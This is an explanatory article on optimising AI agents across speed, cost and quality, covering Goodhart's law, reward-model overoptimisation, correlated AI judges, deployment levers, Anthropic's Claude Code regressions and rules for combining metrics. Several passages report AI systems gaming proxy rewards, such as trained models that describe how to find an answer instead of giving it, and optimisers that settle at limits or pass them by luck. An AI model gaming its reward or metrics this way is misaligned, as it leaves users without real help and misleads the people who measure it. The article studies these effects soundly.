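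This fault has a fixed size, but a *heavy-tailed* distribution produces such surprises at every scale, because the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy as the true value plus an independent error and ask what true value to expect as the score rises. An extreme score can come from an extreme true value or an extreme error, and whichever has the heavier tail is the more likely explanation.

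If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently thicker than the true value's, the expected true value falls back to the average of all candidates, which is what picking at random would give. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

Developers who train a language model on a score usually penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. They measure this distance by the *KL divergence*, which reflects how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score despite this penalty. It can do so while barely differing from the original, by very occasionally producing an answer with an enormous score.

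*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes three regimes, drawing on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) and later work. Optimisation stays useful if the goal has a thicker tail than the proxy's error. As the error's tail gets thicker, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers falls to zero (the weak regime) and then turns negative (the strong regime). In the strong regime, further optimisation lowers the expected value of the goal.

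With normally distributed errors, the true gain keeps growing, as in the table above, even though the correlation among the top scorers disappears because their scores are so close together. These errors belong to the weak regime, so the claim that optimisation becomes useless in that regime is wrong for them.

Maier and colleagues argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down everything people want from such a system, so nobody can measure the error's tail or know in advance where the harm begins. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation. This uncertainty justifies caution, but it is not evidence that the tail is heavy. Their proofs also cover only particular families of distributions, as they acknowledge. A support agent is easier to check, because staff can read conversations from the ten top-scoring versions and judge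 whether those versions deserve their scores.

Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, which are trained to score answers as people would, and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But their reassuring results require the errors to be independent of the true value, and they expect that this is not the case in practice.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that selecting the best score can be worse than choosing at random, even when errors are normally distributed, if the errors are largest where the true value is low. Suppose 50 changes each save 1 second, and their measured savings have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 second. Another 50 each add 1 second but make the agent so erratic that the standard deviation is 3 seconds. On average, the largest measured saving is about 3.2 seconds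 in the first group and 5.7 in the second, so the optimiser will usually pick a change that slows the agent down.

### How reward models behave under pressure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of a proxy score diverging from a true score. Asking people to rate every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label which answer scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy models on these labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

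They used two kinds of optimisation. *Best-of-n* generates *n* answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, and the proxy score kept climbing. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: *d*(α − β*d*)
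- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Each equal increase in *d* takes many more samples than the last. *d* is 1.9 at 100 answers and 3.2 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to about 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline.

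Regressional effects with normal errors can't explain a decline in the true score, since they only make the true gain smaller than the apparent one. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects, which occur when the proxy scores answers unlike those it was trained on. They thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial effects. Their gold score also comes from another model, so the experiments don't capture differences between that score and what people want.

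More recent experiments confirm the gap between the proxy and gold scores, but the gold score doesn't always collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models by reinforcement learning and calculated what share of the proxy gain was not matched by a rise in the gold score. After 600 steps, this share was between 41% and 66%. In one run it had grown from 7% at step 50. In the timing example, by contrast, it stays at 50% however many changes the optimiser tries. The gold score levelled off instead of falling in these experiments, probably because of the KL penalty.

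However, an average that stays level can hide serious damage. Wang and colleagues also asked their models plain factual questions. One family of models answered 35% correctly before training, but only 2% after training against a proxy that favoured displays of diligence. The drop occurred because the trained models typically explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it.

More training data for the proxy helps, with diminishing returns. When Wang and colleagues selected the best of 64 answers, the unbacked share of the gain was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026) used a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the highest true gain an optimiser can reach grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of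 comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 adds as much gain as going from 10,000 to about 260,000. For their smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fits almost as well.

The effect of optimising a proxy depends on where its errors lie as well as how many there are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses a small exact model in which the true reward starts at 0.31. When the proxy overrates answers that are initially rare, the true reward rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 under stronger optimisation. The true reward falls from the outset if the proxy instead overrates an answer that is already common.

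Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers to each question. In six combinations, answers in the top eighth by score were worse than average. All six involved writing code, and there were no such failures in the other four tasks, which included mathematics and science questions. In the worst case, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random.

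*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result depends on a proxy's accuracy among the best answers, not on its average accuracy. This makes sense, because with 64 candidates about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. In Gui and colleagues' data, though, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which combinations needed a limit on the number of candidates almost as well as a check of the top scores, so it is still useful when that check isn't practical.

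### Do more metrics help?

Suppose the 100 changes now aim to improve quality, with true effects that have a standard deviation of 1 point, and nine AI judges score each change. Each judge's error also has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the optimiser selects by the average of the nine scores. How much this helps depends on how far the judges make the same mistakes:

| Judges | Apparent gain | True gain |
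|---|---|---|
| One judge | 3.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Nine with identical errors | 3.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Nine with an error correlation of 0.39 | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Nine with independent errors | 2.6 points | 2.4 points |

The average error correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *k* judges with an average error correlation of φ carry as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent judges. These nine are therefore equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

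The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers.

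Using the lower of two scores can fail for the same reason. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the lower score from two proxies from different families. Independent judges preferred its answers to the untrained model's 61% of the time, compared with 67% for a model trained on a single proxy. They tested this with only two training runs, but a shared weakness is a plausible explanation, since neither proxy could check facts.

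Adding a metric for something else is more promising. In the timing example, suppose the optimiser also measures quality, with an independent error of 1 point, and selects the change with the highest sum of seconds saved and points gained. On average, the selected change actually saves 0.7 seconds and gains 0.7 points. That is less than half the time saved when selecting on time alone, but quality improves instead of falling by 0.9 points. If a shared flaw gave both metrics the same error, the true gains would drop to about 0.6 each, while the apparent gains would rise from 2.2 to 2.8 each.

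Errors in a clock's measurements are unlikely to be related to errors in an AI judge's scores. But if one judge scores correctness, clarity and politeness, the errors in those scores are probably related, because a confident tone could raise all three. Tracking all three would then give the company not much more protection than tracking one.

Measuring the winner again on fresh data also works well against luck. In the first example, a second timing would on average show the true 1.8 seconds. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average overstatement, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. But a judge that rewards confident wrong answers will also reward them in fresh conversations. To catch those answers, the company needs a check that doesn't make the same mistakes as the judge, such as whether the refund reached the customer's account.

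## When speed, cost and quality really conflict

The timing example assumed that changes that save time tend to lower quality. How strong this tendency is depends on how much waste the baseline contains. If the support agent looks up the same order twice in every conversation, an optimiser can delete the second look-up and make the agent faster and cheaper without affecting its answers. Once all such waste is gone, the agent is on the Pareto frontier, and any further saving requires giving up something useful.

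An owner can prove that a version is behind the frontier by finding a better one, but cannot in practice prove that it is on the frontier, because somebody may find a better one later.

When two systems do very different amounts of work for the same result, one may be wasting effort. *VIALS-AA* (2026), by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested models on questions about scientific images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, but Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Claude may need some of the extra calls. To find out, the system's owner would have to remove them and repeat the test.

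A gain on two metrics can also come with a loss on the third. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in roughly 75. But according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much at launch. If both models used a similar mix of input and output tokens, Astra cost more per task unless it used at most 40% as many tokens as Sol.

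### What each lever does

The owner of an AI service can change its speed, cost and quality in several ways:

| Lever | Time per task | Cost per task | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Longer | Higher | Usually higher |
| Parallel attempts | Similar | Multiplied by the number of attempts | Higher if something can pick out the right answer |
| Batching requests | Longer | Lower | Unchanged |
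| Smaller model | Usually shorter | Lower | Usually lower |
| Routing easy tasks to a cheap model | Usually shorter | Lower | Depends on the routing |
| Caching repeated input | Shorter | Usually lower | Unchanged |
| Lower numerical precision | Shorter | Lower | Unchanged or slightly lower |

**Longer reasoning.** A language model writes one token at a time, so every intermediate step it writes before answering takes time and money. These steps can help it break a problem into parts and catch its own mistakes, but the returns diminish, as Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) illustrates. At its highest reasoning setting, Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and cost $6.44 per task. At the next setting down, it scored about a point less and cost under $3.90. The lower setting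 did better on one of the tests, GDP.pdf, where it scored 33.4% against 28.0%.

Cutting reasoning short can greatly reduce quality. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a model) are published by their developers. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 of these services with copies that the firm ran itself. On 250 science questions, its own copy of a model called GLM-5.3 Flash scored 55.4%. Two services that produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens scored 48.4% and 48.6%. Two others stopped every response at about 32,000 tokens and scored 22.3% and 28.5%, because about half of their responses hit the limit before reaching an answer. A hard limit is particularly wasteful because the customer still pays for the reasoning in those unfinished responses.

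Running three attempts in parallel triples the cost but takes only as long as the slowest attempt. How much it helps depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose the support agent always resolves 70% of requests correctly and gets each of the others right one time in three, for an average of 80%. With three attempts, at least one is right for 91% of requests. If a reliable check can find the right one, quality rises by 11 points and the cost rises from $0.50 to $1.50. If the company takes a majority vote instead, and the wrong attempts agree with each other, quality falls to 78%, because at least two of the three attempts are usually wrong on the harder requests.

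The VIALS-AA test ran every task three times. Models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. Running several attempts in parallel could therefore help the less consistent models, provided there is a way to identify a correct answer.

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and batching lets one reading serve many requests. Suppose each step takes 20 milliseconds to read the weights, plus half a millisecond per request. With one request, a token uses 20.5 milliseconds of chip time. With 40 requests, a step takes 40 milliseconds and produces 40 tokens, so each token uses 1 millisecond. The provider's cost per token falls by 95%, but each customer's answer appears at about half the speed, and some customers have to wait for a batch to start. Batching this heavily works well for overnight reports but often poorly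 for live conversations.

**Smaller models.** A smaller model does less computation for each token. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gives scores of 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 55 for Terra and 51 for Luna. Terra cost about 50% less per task than Sol, and Luna about 80% less. These scores date from July and are not comparable with the November ones. Whether four points matter depends on the work, since a model that does worse on difficult science questions may answer questions about delivery dates just as well.

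**Routing.** Because tasks differ in difficulty, sending the easy ones to a cheap model can cut costs without lowering quality. Suppose half of all support requests are easy. An expensive model at $0.50 per request and a cheap one at $0.10 both resolve 95% of these, but on hard requests the expensive model resolves 65% and the cheap one 35%. Perfect routing keeps overall quality at 80% and cuts the average cost from $0.50 to $0.30, ignoring the small cost of the routing itself. If the router mistakes one hard request in five for an easy one, quality drops to 77% and the average cost to $0.26. An optimiser that minimises only cost would therefore select for these mistakes.

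**Caching.** Providers can store the work of processing text that the model has already read. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charged 25% more than its normal input price to store text in the cache and 90% less to read it back. Suppose 40,000 of the support agent's 60,000 input tokens are instructions and policies that never change. Reading them from the cache costs $0.02 instead of $0.20, so a request costs $0.32 instead of $0.50. The model still receives the same text, so quality should not change. But if requests arrive so rarely that the cache expires each time, the company pays to store the text every time and a request costs $0.55.

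**Lower precision.** A provider can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 or 16. The chip then has less to read for each token, but rounding the weights could make answers worse. In the endpoint comparison, all three services that ran GLM-5.3 Flash with 4-bit weights scored between 97% and 104% of the 8-bit copy's score, with no statistically significant difference. The margin of error on the scores averaged about 4 points either way, so the comparison could have missed a small loss in quality.

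Of the 103 services, 24 scored below the firm's own copies. Artificial Analysis notes that providers give up accuracy for speed and cost, but it traced some of the lower scores to faults. Two services running the model Muse Spark Open turned booking IDs from text into numbers, and scored about 50% on a test of tool use instead of 59%. Fixing this fault would raise quality without requiring more computation.

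### Why giving up early looks cheap

Suppose one agent gives up quickly when a request looks difficult. It costs $0.30 per attempt and succeeds half the time. Another keeps going, costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. The first is 40% cheaper per attempt, but it costs $0.60 per success, while the second costs about $0.56.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, an agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed. An agent that costs *c* per attempt therefore has an expected cost of *c*/*p* per success. This assumes that somebody notices each failure and that another attempt has the same chance of succeeding. Neither is true of a request that the agent always gets wrong, so cost per success can make an unreliable agent look cheaper than it is.

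It also leaves out the harm a failure causes. If every failed request leads to a $15 conversation with a human, the total cost per request is $7.80 for the agent that gives up and $2.00 for the persistent one. The persistent agent is cheaper whenever a failure costs more than $0.50.

The same calculation changes the ranking of the four versions of the support agent compared earlier. Version D had by far the lowest cost per correct resolution, at $0.21, but it is the most expensive once the human conversations are included, at $4.35 per request. Version C is the most expensive to run but has the lowest total cost, at $2.40 per request.

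One service in the endpoint comparison cut off GLM-5.3's responses at 16,384 tokens and scored 7.6% on the science questions, against 63.6% for the firm's own copy. To match that copy's cost per correct answer, the service would have to cost less than an eighth as much per question.

### The frontier moves

A trade-off between cost and quality may not last long, because the price of a given level of quality keeps falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year.

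Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004. The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first achieves it, at 66% per quarter, and the decline slows to 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

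The rate also varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates by Erol and colleagues that the "cost-of-pass", a form of cost per success, fell 24.5-fold per year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold on harder problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. An owner can't assume that the price of their own task will fall 13-fold. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

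The frontier moves quickly. In a November 2026 comparison, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier, at around 15% of the cost per task. A company paying for Astra could apparently switch and save about 85% without losing quality.

But equal overall scores can hide losses on particular tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the firm's index for coding agents because it dropped 14 points on one test, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. Leaving out facts can save tokens, though the comparison doesn't establish that this explains the savings. For an owner whose agent answers questions, that test may matter more than the overall score.

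A price change can also move the frontier, even when the models stay the same. At its highest setting, Gemini 4 Neon scored one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon, took 21 minutes per task instead of 36, and cost $6.44 instead of $7.76. Artificial Analysis attributes the whole cost saving to cheaper tokens, since Neon used about 15% more of them. However, the $7.76 is based on Carbon's standard price, and Google was selling Carbon at half price until the end of November. At that discount, a task on Carbon would have cost about $3.90, so Neon scored higher and was faster but cost more. When the discount ended, Neon became better on all three metrics.

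An owner should therefore compare both versions at the same prices, or an optimiser may get credit for a provider's price cut. Old compromises are also worth revisiting, since a company that accepted worse answers in January to save money may be able to afford better ones by June.

Even as prices fall, the trade-off remains at any given moment. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how a given level of performance quickly gets cheaper, while reasoning models still do better on many tasks when people spend more on running them. An optimiser that can change only an agent's instructions gains nothing from a cheaper model until somebody switches the agent to it.

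### Speed and stability in software delivery

DORA, a research programme now at Google, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade and repeatedly found that speed and stability tend to go together. Teams that release often also tend to have fewer failed releases and shorter outages, although many managers have assumed that a team can't release changes both quickly and safely. DORA measures speed by how often a team releases software and how long a change takes to reach users, and stability by how many releases cause failures and how quickly the team recovers.

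The usual explanation is that fast teams release small changes. A change of 20 lines is easier to review and test than one of 2,000, and easier to undo if it fails. Automated tests help with both speed and quality, because they find faults sooner and save people from checking by hand.

This is good evidence against a fixed trade-off, but it comes from comparing teams. A team with good tests and small changes can be both faster and safer than a team without them, because the second team is far behind the frontier. If a manager orders the second team to release twice as often, it may skip its existing checks. Speed would then rise and stability would fall, even though the two go together across teams.

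Using AI seems to have had a similar effect. *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026) summarises DORA's 2025 report, which found that adopting AI raises both the amount of software that teams deliver and the instability of their releases. Small changes and reliable ways to undo them gave some protection. *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026) presents the same research and identifies code review as a bottleneck. That fits the company whose developers doubled their output, where pull requests increased much faster than the number of reviewers.

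DORA's May 2026 report, as described in DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), shows productivity dipping for the first one to three months after a team adopts AI and then climbing. A company that compares the second month with the month before adoption could therefore reject a change that would have raised productivity later.

The instability may also be temporary. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026) draws on more than 22 million test runs from August 2026. It appeared in Confident Commit, the newsletter of CircleCI, which sells automated code testing. The success rate on main branches, the versions of the code that teams release from, had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing failures sooner. But most teams were not shipping faster. Activity on unfinished changes had risen 40% since the first quarter, as developers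 started more work than they could review and integrate.

Some companies have responded by spending more on checks. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase in code changes led Spotify to review its quality controls and change its testing, monitoring and capacity to undo releases. With extra checks like these, a team may keep both its speed and its stability but spend more money.

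### How Claude Code got worse in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. Anthropic intended each change to make the product faster or less wordy, but each lowered quality in a different way.

The change on March 4 was a real trade-off. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the agent sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In its own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. It also helped users stay within their usage limits. Anthropic judged the loss in quality worthwhile, but many users disagreed. Users could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic added notices to remind them,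 but most stayed on the default. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

On March 26 Anthropic tried to make it cheaper and faster to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the agent gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices and began to repeat itself. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits faster than expected. The change therefore made quality worse and probably raised costs as well. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

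On April 16 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. To make it briefer, the company added an instruction to the harness, the prompts, tools and control code around the model. The instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the instructions one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

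On the tests that Anthropic ran before the release, the word limit would have looked like a Pareto improvement, with shorter output and no measured loss of quality. The loss appeared in a test that the company ran later. The limit may have affected the code because a model uses the text it writes between tool calls to work out what to do next.

Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments also made the deletion bug harder to reproduce.

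Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce quality will also go through a trial period and reach users gradually. More of its staff will use the same version as the public, which should help them notice problems that the tests miss.

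## Turning several metrics into one objective

An optimiser that compares hundreds of versions can't ask the owner to choose between every pair like B and C. The owner can settle such choices in advance by giving it a rule that ranks any two versions. Three rules are common:

| Rule | What the optimiser does | What the owner must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximises *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … | A weight *w* for each metric *m* |
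| Floors and budgets | Maximises *m*₁ subject to *m*₂ ≥ *c*₂, *m*₃ ≥ *c*₃, … | A limit *c* for every metric except the first |
| Priority order | Maximises *m*₁, then uses *m*₂ to choose among the versions that tie, and so on | An order of importance |

For metrics where lower is better, such as cost, the weight is negative or the limit is a maximum.

### Weights are exchange rates

Suppose the company values a correct resolution at $15, because a conversation with human staff costs that much, and counts each second of waiting as a loss of one cent. The score per request is 15 × share resolved − cost − 0.01 × seconds. C scores highest at $12.25, followed by B at $11.97, the baseline at $11.30 and D at $10.57.

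At these weights, a percentage point of quality is worth 15 cents or 15 seconds, and the optimiser will give up a point whenever doing so saves more than that. The result depends heavily on the $15 value assigned to a resolution. D scores highest if a resolution is worth less than $3.33, B if it is worth between $3.33 and $10.33, and C if it is worth more.

As long as every weight favours improvement, the version with the highest weighted sum is on the Pareto frontier, because any version that was better on one metric and no worse on the others would score higher. But the exchange rate between metrics stays the same however bad one of them gets. A company might accept a drop in quality from 90% to 89% to save 15 cents per request, but not a drop from 60% to 59% for the same saving, if customers are already leaving.

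A weighted sum can also miss a version on the frontier, whatever the weights. Suppose two metrics run from 0 to 1, higher is better, and the available versions score (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1). Each version beats each of the others on one metric, so all three are on the frontier. If the first metric has a weight of *w* and the second 1 − *w*, the weighted sums are *w*, 0.45 and 1 − *w*. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so the middle version never has the highest score.

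On a graph, the middle version lies below the straight line joining the other two. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such points *unsupported* and notes that weighted sums may miss them when the choice is among separate versions. Suitable weights can reach every point on a frontier that bulges outwards everywhere, but only the two ends of one that curves inwards. In that case a weighted sum tends to pick extreme solutions, as *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns. In the example, moving *w* from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the optimiser from one extreme to the other.

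The blind spot does no harm if the owner can mix versions and cares only about the average result. Using each extreme half the time gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the middle version. But if the metrics are quality and speed, mixing gives half the customers a slow, correct answer and the other half an instant, useless one. An owner who wants every customer to have a tolerable experience will prefer the middle version.

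### Floors and budgets

A limit can select the middle version. If the owner asks for the highest score on the first metric among versions that score at least 0.4 on the second, (1, 0) is excluded and (0.45, 0.45) beats (0, 1). Similarly, a company that wants the highest resolution rate for at most $0.50 and 30 seconds per request gets B.

With a short list of versions, the optimiser can discard those that break a limit and take the best of the rest. Training a model offers no such list, because it adjusts an enormous number of weights a little at a time. Developers therefore often turn the limit into a price, known as a *Lagrange multiplier* and written λ. The optimiser maximises quality − λ × (cost / budget − 1), and after each round it updates the price:

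λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost / budget − 1))

Here η is a small step size. The owner sets the budget, and the procedure finds λ, the exchange rate between quality and cost. If the budget is $0.50, the average cost is $0.60 and η is 0.1, λ rises by 0.02 per round until the cost changes. If the cost then drops to $0.45, λ falls by 0.01 per round. When λ reaches zero, the optimiser goes back to maximising quality alone.

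Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this method in *LACONIC* to train small language models to solve mathematics problems within an average token budget. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one received 0. Penalising every token made answers extremely short early in training, so they changed the method to penalise only tokens above the budget. They also capped λ. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, a correct answer of maximum length scores 1 − λ, so a λ above 1 would make it score less than a short wrong answer.

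The owner can instead ask for the shortest answers that keep accuracy above a floor. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, started from this version but found that gradually adjusting the weight on accuracy needed too much tuning. Instead, they cut the token budget for a training question if the model solved it at least 80% of the time, and otherwise reset the budget to the maximum. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this shortened answers by 65% and raised accuracy by 15%, averaged over five tests.

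Enforcing a limit through an adjustable weight, λ, has a weakness that a plain limit doesn't have. The optimiser is still maximising a weighted sum at every moment, so it misses the same solutions as before. With the same three versions and a floor of 0.4 on the second metric, the optimiser starts at (1, 0), which breaks the floor, so λ rises. When λ passes 1, the optimiser jumps to (0, 1), which is well above the floor, so λ falls and the optimiser jumps back. Over time it averages (0.6, 0.4), which meets the floor, but whenever training stops, the result is one of the two extremes.

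*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place between them. No fixed weights are guaranteed to produce this behaviour, and methods that adjust the weights during training don't in general settle on it either. The paper proposes continuing to update the weights while the robot works, so that its time averages out correctly. This suits a patrol, where only the totals matter, better than a support service, where each customer gets a single answer.

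### What happens at the limit

An optimiser gains nothing by staying clear of a limit. If the company asks for the cheapest agent that resolves at least 80% of requests, and an agent resolves 84%, the optimiser will give up the extra four points wherever doing so saves money. The system therefore tends to settle at that floor, so a company that hopes for 84% but would accept 80% should expect 80%. In Liu, Zhao and colleagues' training runs, average length quickly fell below the budget and then stayed close to it, for budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

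Once a system is at the limit set for a metric, measurement error determines whether it passes. Suppose a company requires at least 80% of requests to be resolved, and the optimiser finds 20 cheap versions that each truly resolve 78%. If the company tests each version on 400 fresh conversations, each has about an 18% chance of scoring 80% or more by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 98%. Raising the minimum score to 83% reduces this to about 17%, but the company will then reject many versions that do resolve 80%.

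This problem also occurs in training classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. According to *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), developers should expect a model that meets a limit on its training data to break it slightly on new data. The paper recommends using separate data to enforce the limit. Small samples make the violations worse. In the worst of seven experiments in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), the classifier had to meet 16 limits for different regions, some with very little data. The paper's new methods broke the limits by at most 0.095 in training, but by between 0.075 and 0.19 in testing. Results on the larger datasets were much more consistent.

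A limit also holds only for the mix of tasks used to enforce it. The model that Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained to average 2,000 tokens averaged 2,462 on their four mathematics tests and 3,976 on the hardest, AIME 2024. This was probably partly because the tests allowed much longer answers than the training did. A company that tunes its agent to average $0.50 a request on last year's requests could similarly overspend if this year's are harder.

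### Priority orders

An owner who ranks the goals by priority doesn't need to set weights or limits. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods that maximise a first reward, then maximise a second among the behaviours that are best on the first, and so on. This suits goals that the owner would never trade away. If a support agent must always check a customer's identity before changing an account, no saving should justify skipping the check.

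Ranking the metrics and using the lower ones only to break ties works badly for speed, cost and quality, because ties on a continuous metric are rare. If quality comes first, C wins with 90%, whatever it costs. A version that resolved 90.1% for $9 per request would beat C. Cost and time would matter only if two versions had exactly the same resolution rate, so in practice the company would be optimising quality alone.

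The usual fix is to set a threshold above which the first metric stops counting. If the company treats everything from 80% upwards as equally good, the baseline, B and C tie on quality, and B wins on cost. The threshold then acts like a floor, and the optimiser again has no reason to keep quality above 80%. But if no version reaches 80%, a floor rules out every version, while a priority order still picks the one with the highest quality.

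Thresholds are harder to use in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the Bellman equation, the recursive formula behind many such methods, doesn't apply to problems with thresholds. Earlier approaches were therefore heuristics without guarantees, and some never reached their goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes that help in many cases.

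### Agreeing on one number

Companies that run online experiments show different versions of a website to different users. They have long had to decide which version wins when each does better on different metrics. Many use an *overall evaluation criterion*, a single number agreed in advance. Ronny Kohavi, who ran experiments at Microsoft, said in a 2008 talk that this criterion was the one thing to remember. He advised organisations to agree early on what they are optimising, and called getting that agreement "a huge step forward".

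An overall evaluation criterion can be a single metric, such as the number of days a user is active, or a weighted sum of several. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Overall Evaluation Criterion" mean?*, quoting Kohavi and colleagues, explains that its main advantage is that the company settles the trade-offs once for many experiments. Otherwise, people who have already seen the results can argue for weights that favour the version they like.

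Agreement is hard because people in different jobs see different costs. Suppose the finance team thinks a failed request costs the company $3, since most customers click on a help page. The support team says $8, and the account managers, who deal with customers threatening to leave, say $15. At the exchange rates worked out above, finance would choose D, support would choose B and the account managers would choose C. But they don't need to agree on an exact figure, because any value between $3.33 and $10.33 leads to B. It may be enough for finance to accept that a failure costs at least $4 and for the account managers to accept that it costs no more than $10.

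The agreed number is still a proxy. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) defines the criterion as a measure of user behaviour that people assume correlates with service quality. Kohavi suggested aiming for customer lifetime value instead of short-term revenue. A two-week experiment can't measure that, so the company needs a metric it can measure sooner. One component Kohavi mentioned, time on site, would also rise if a support agent made customers explain their problem three times.

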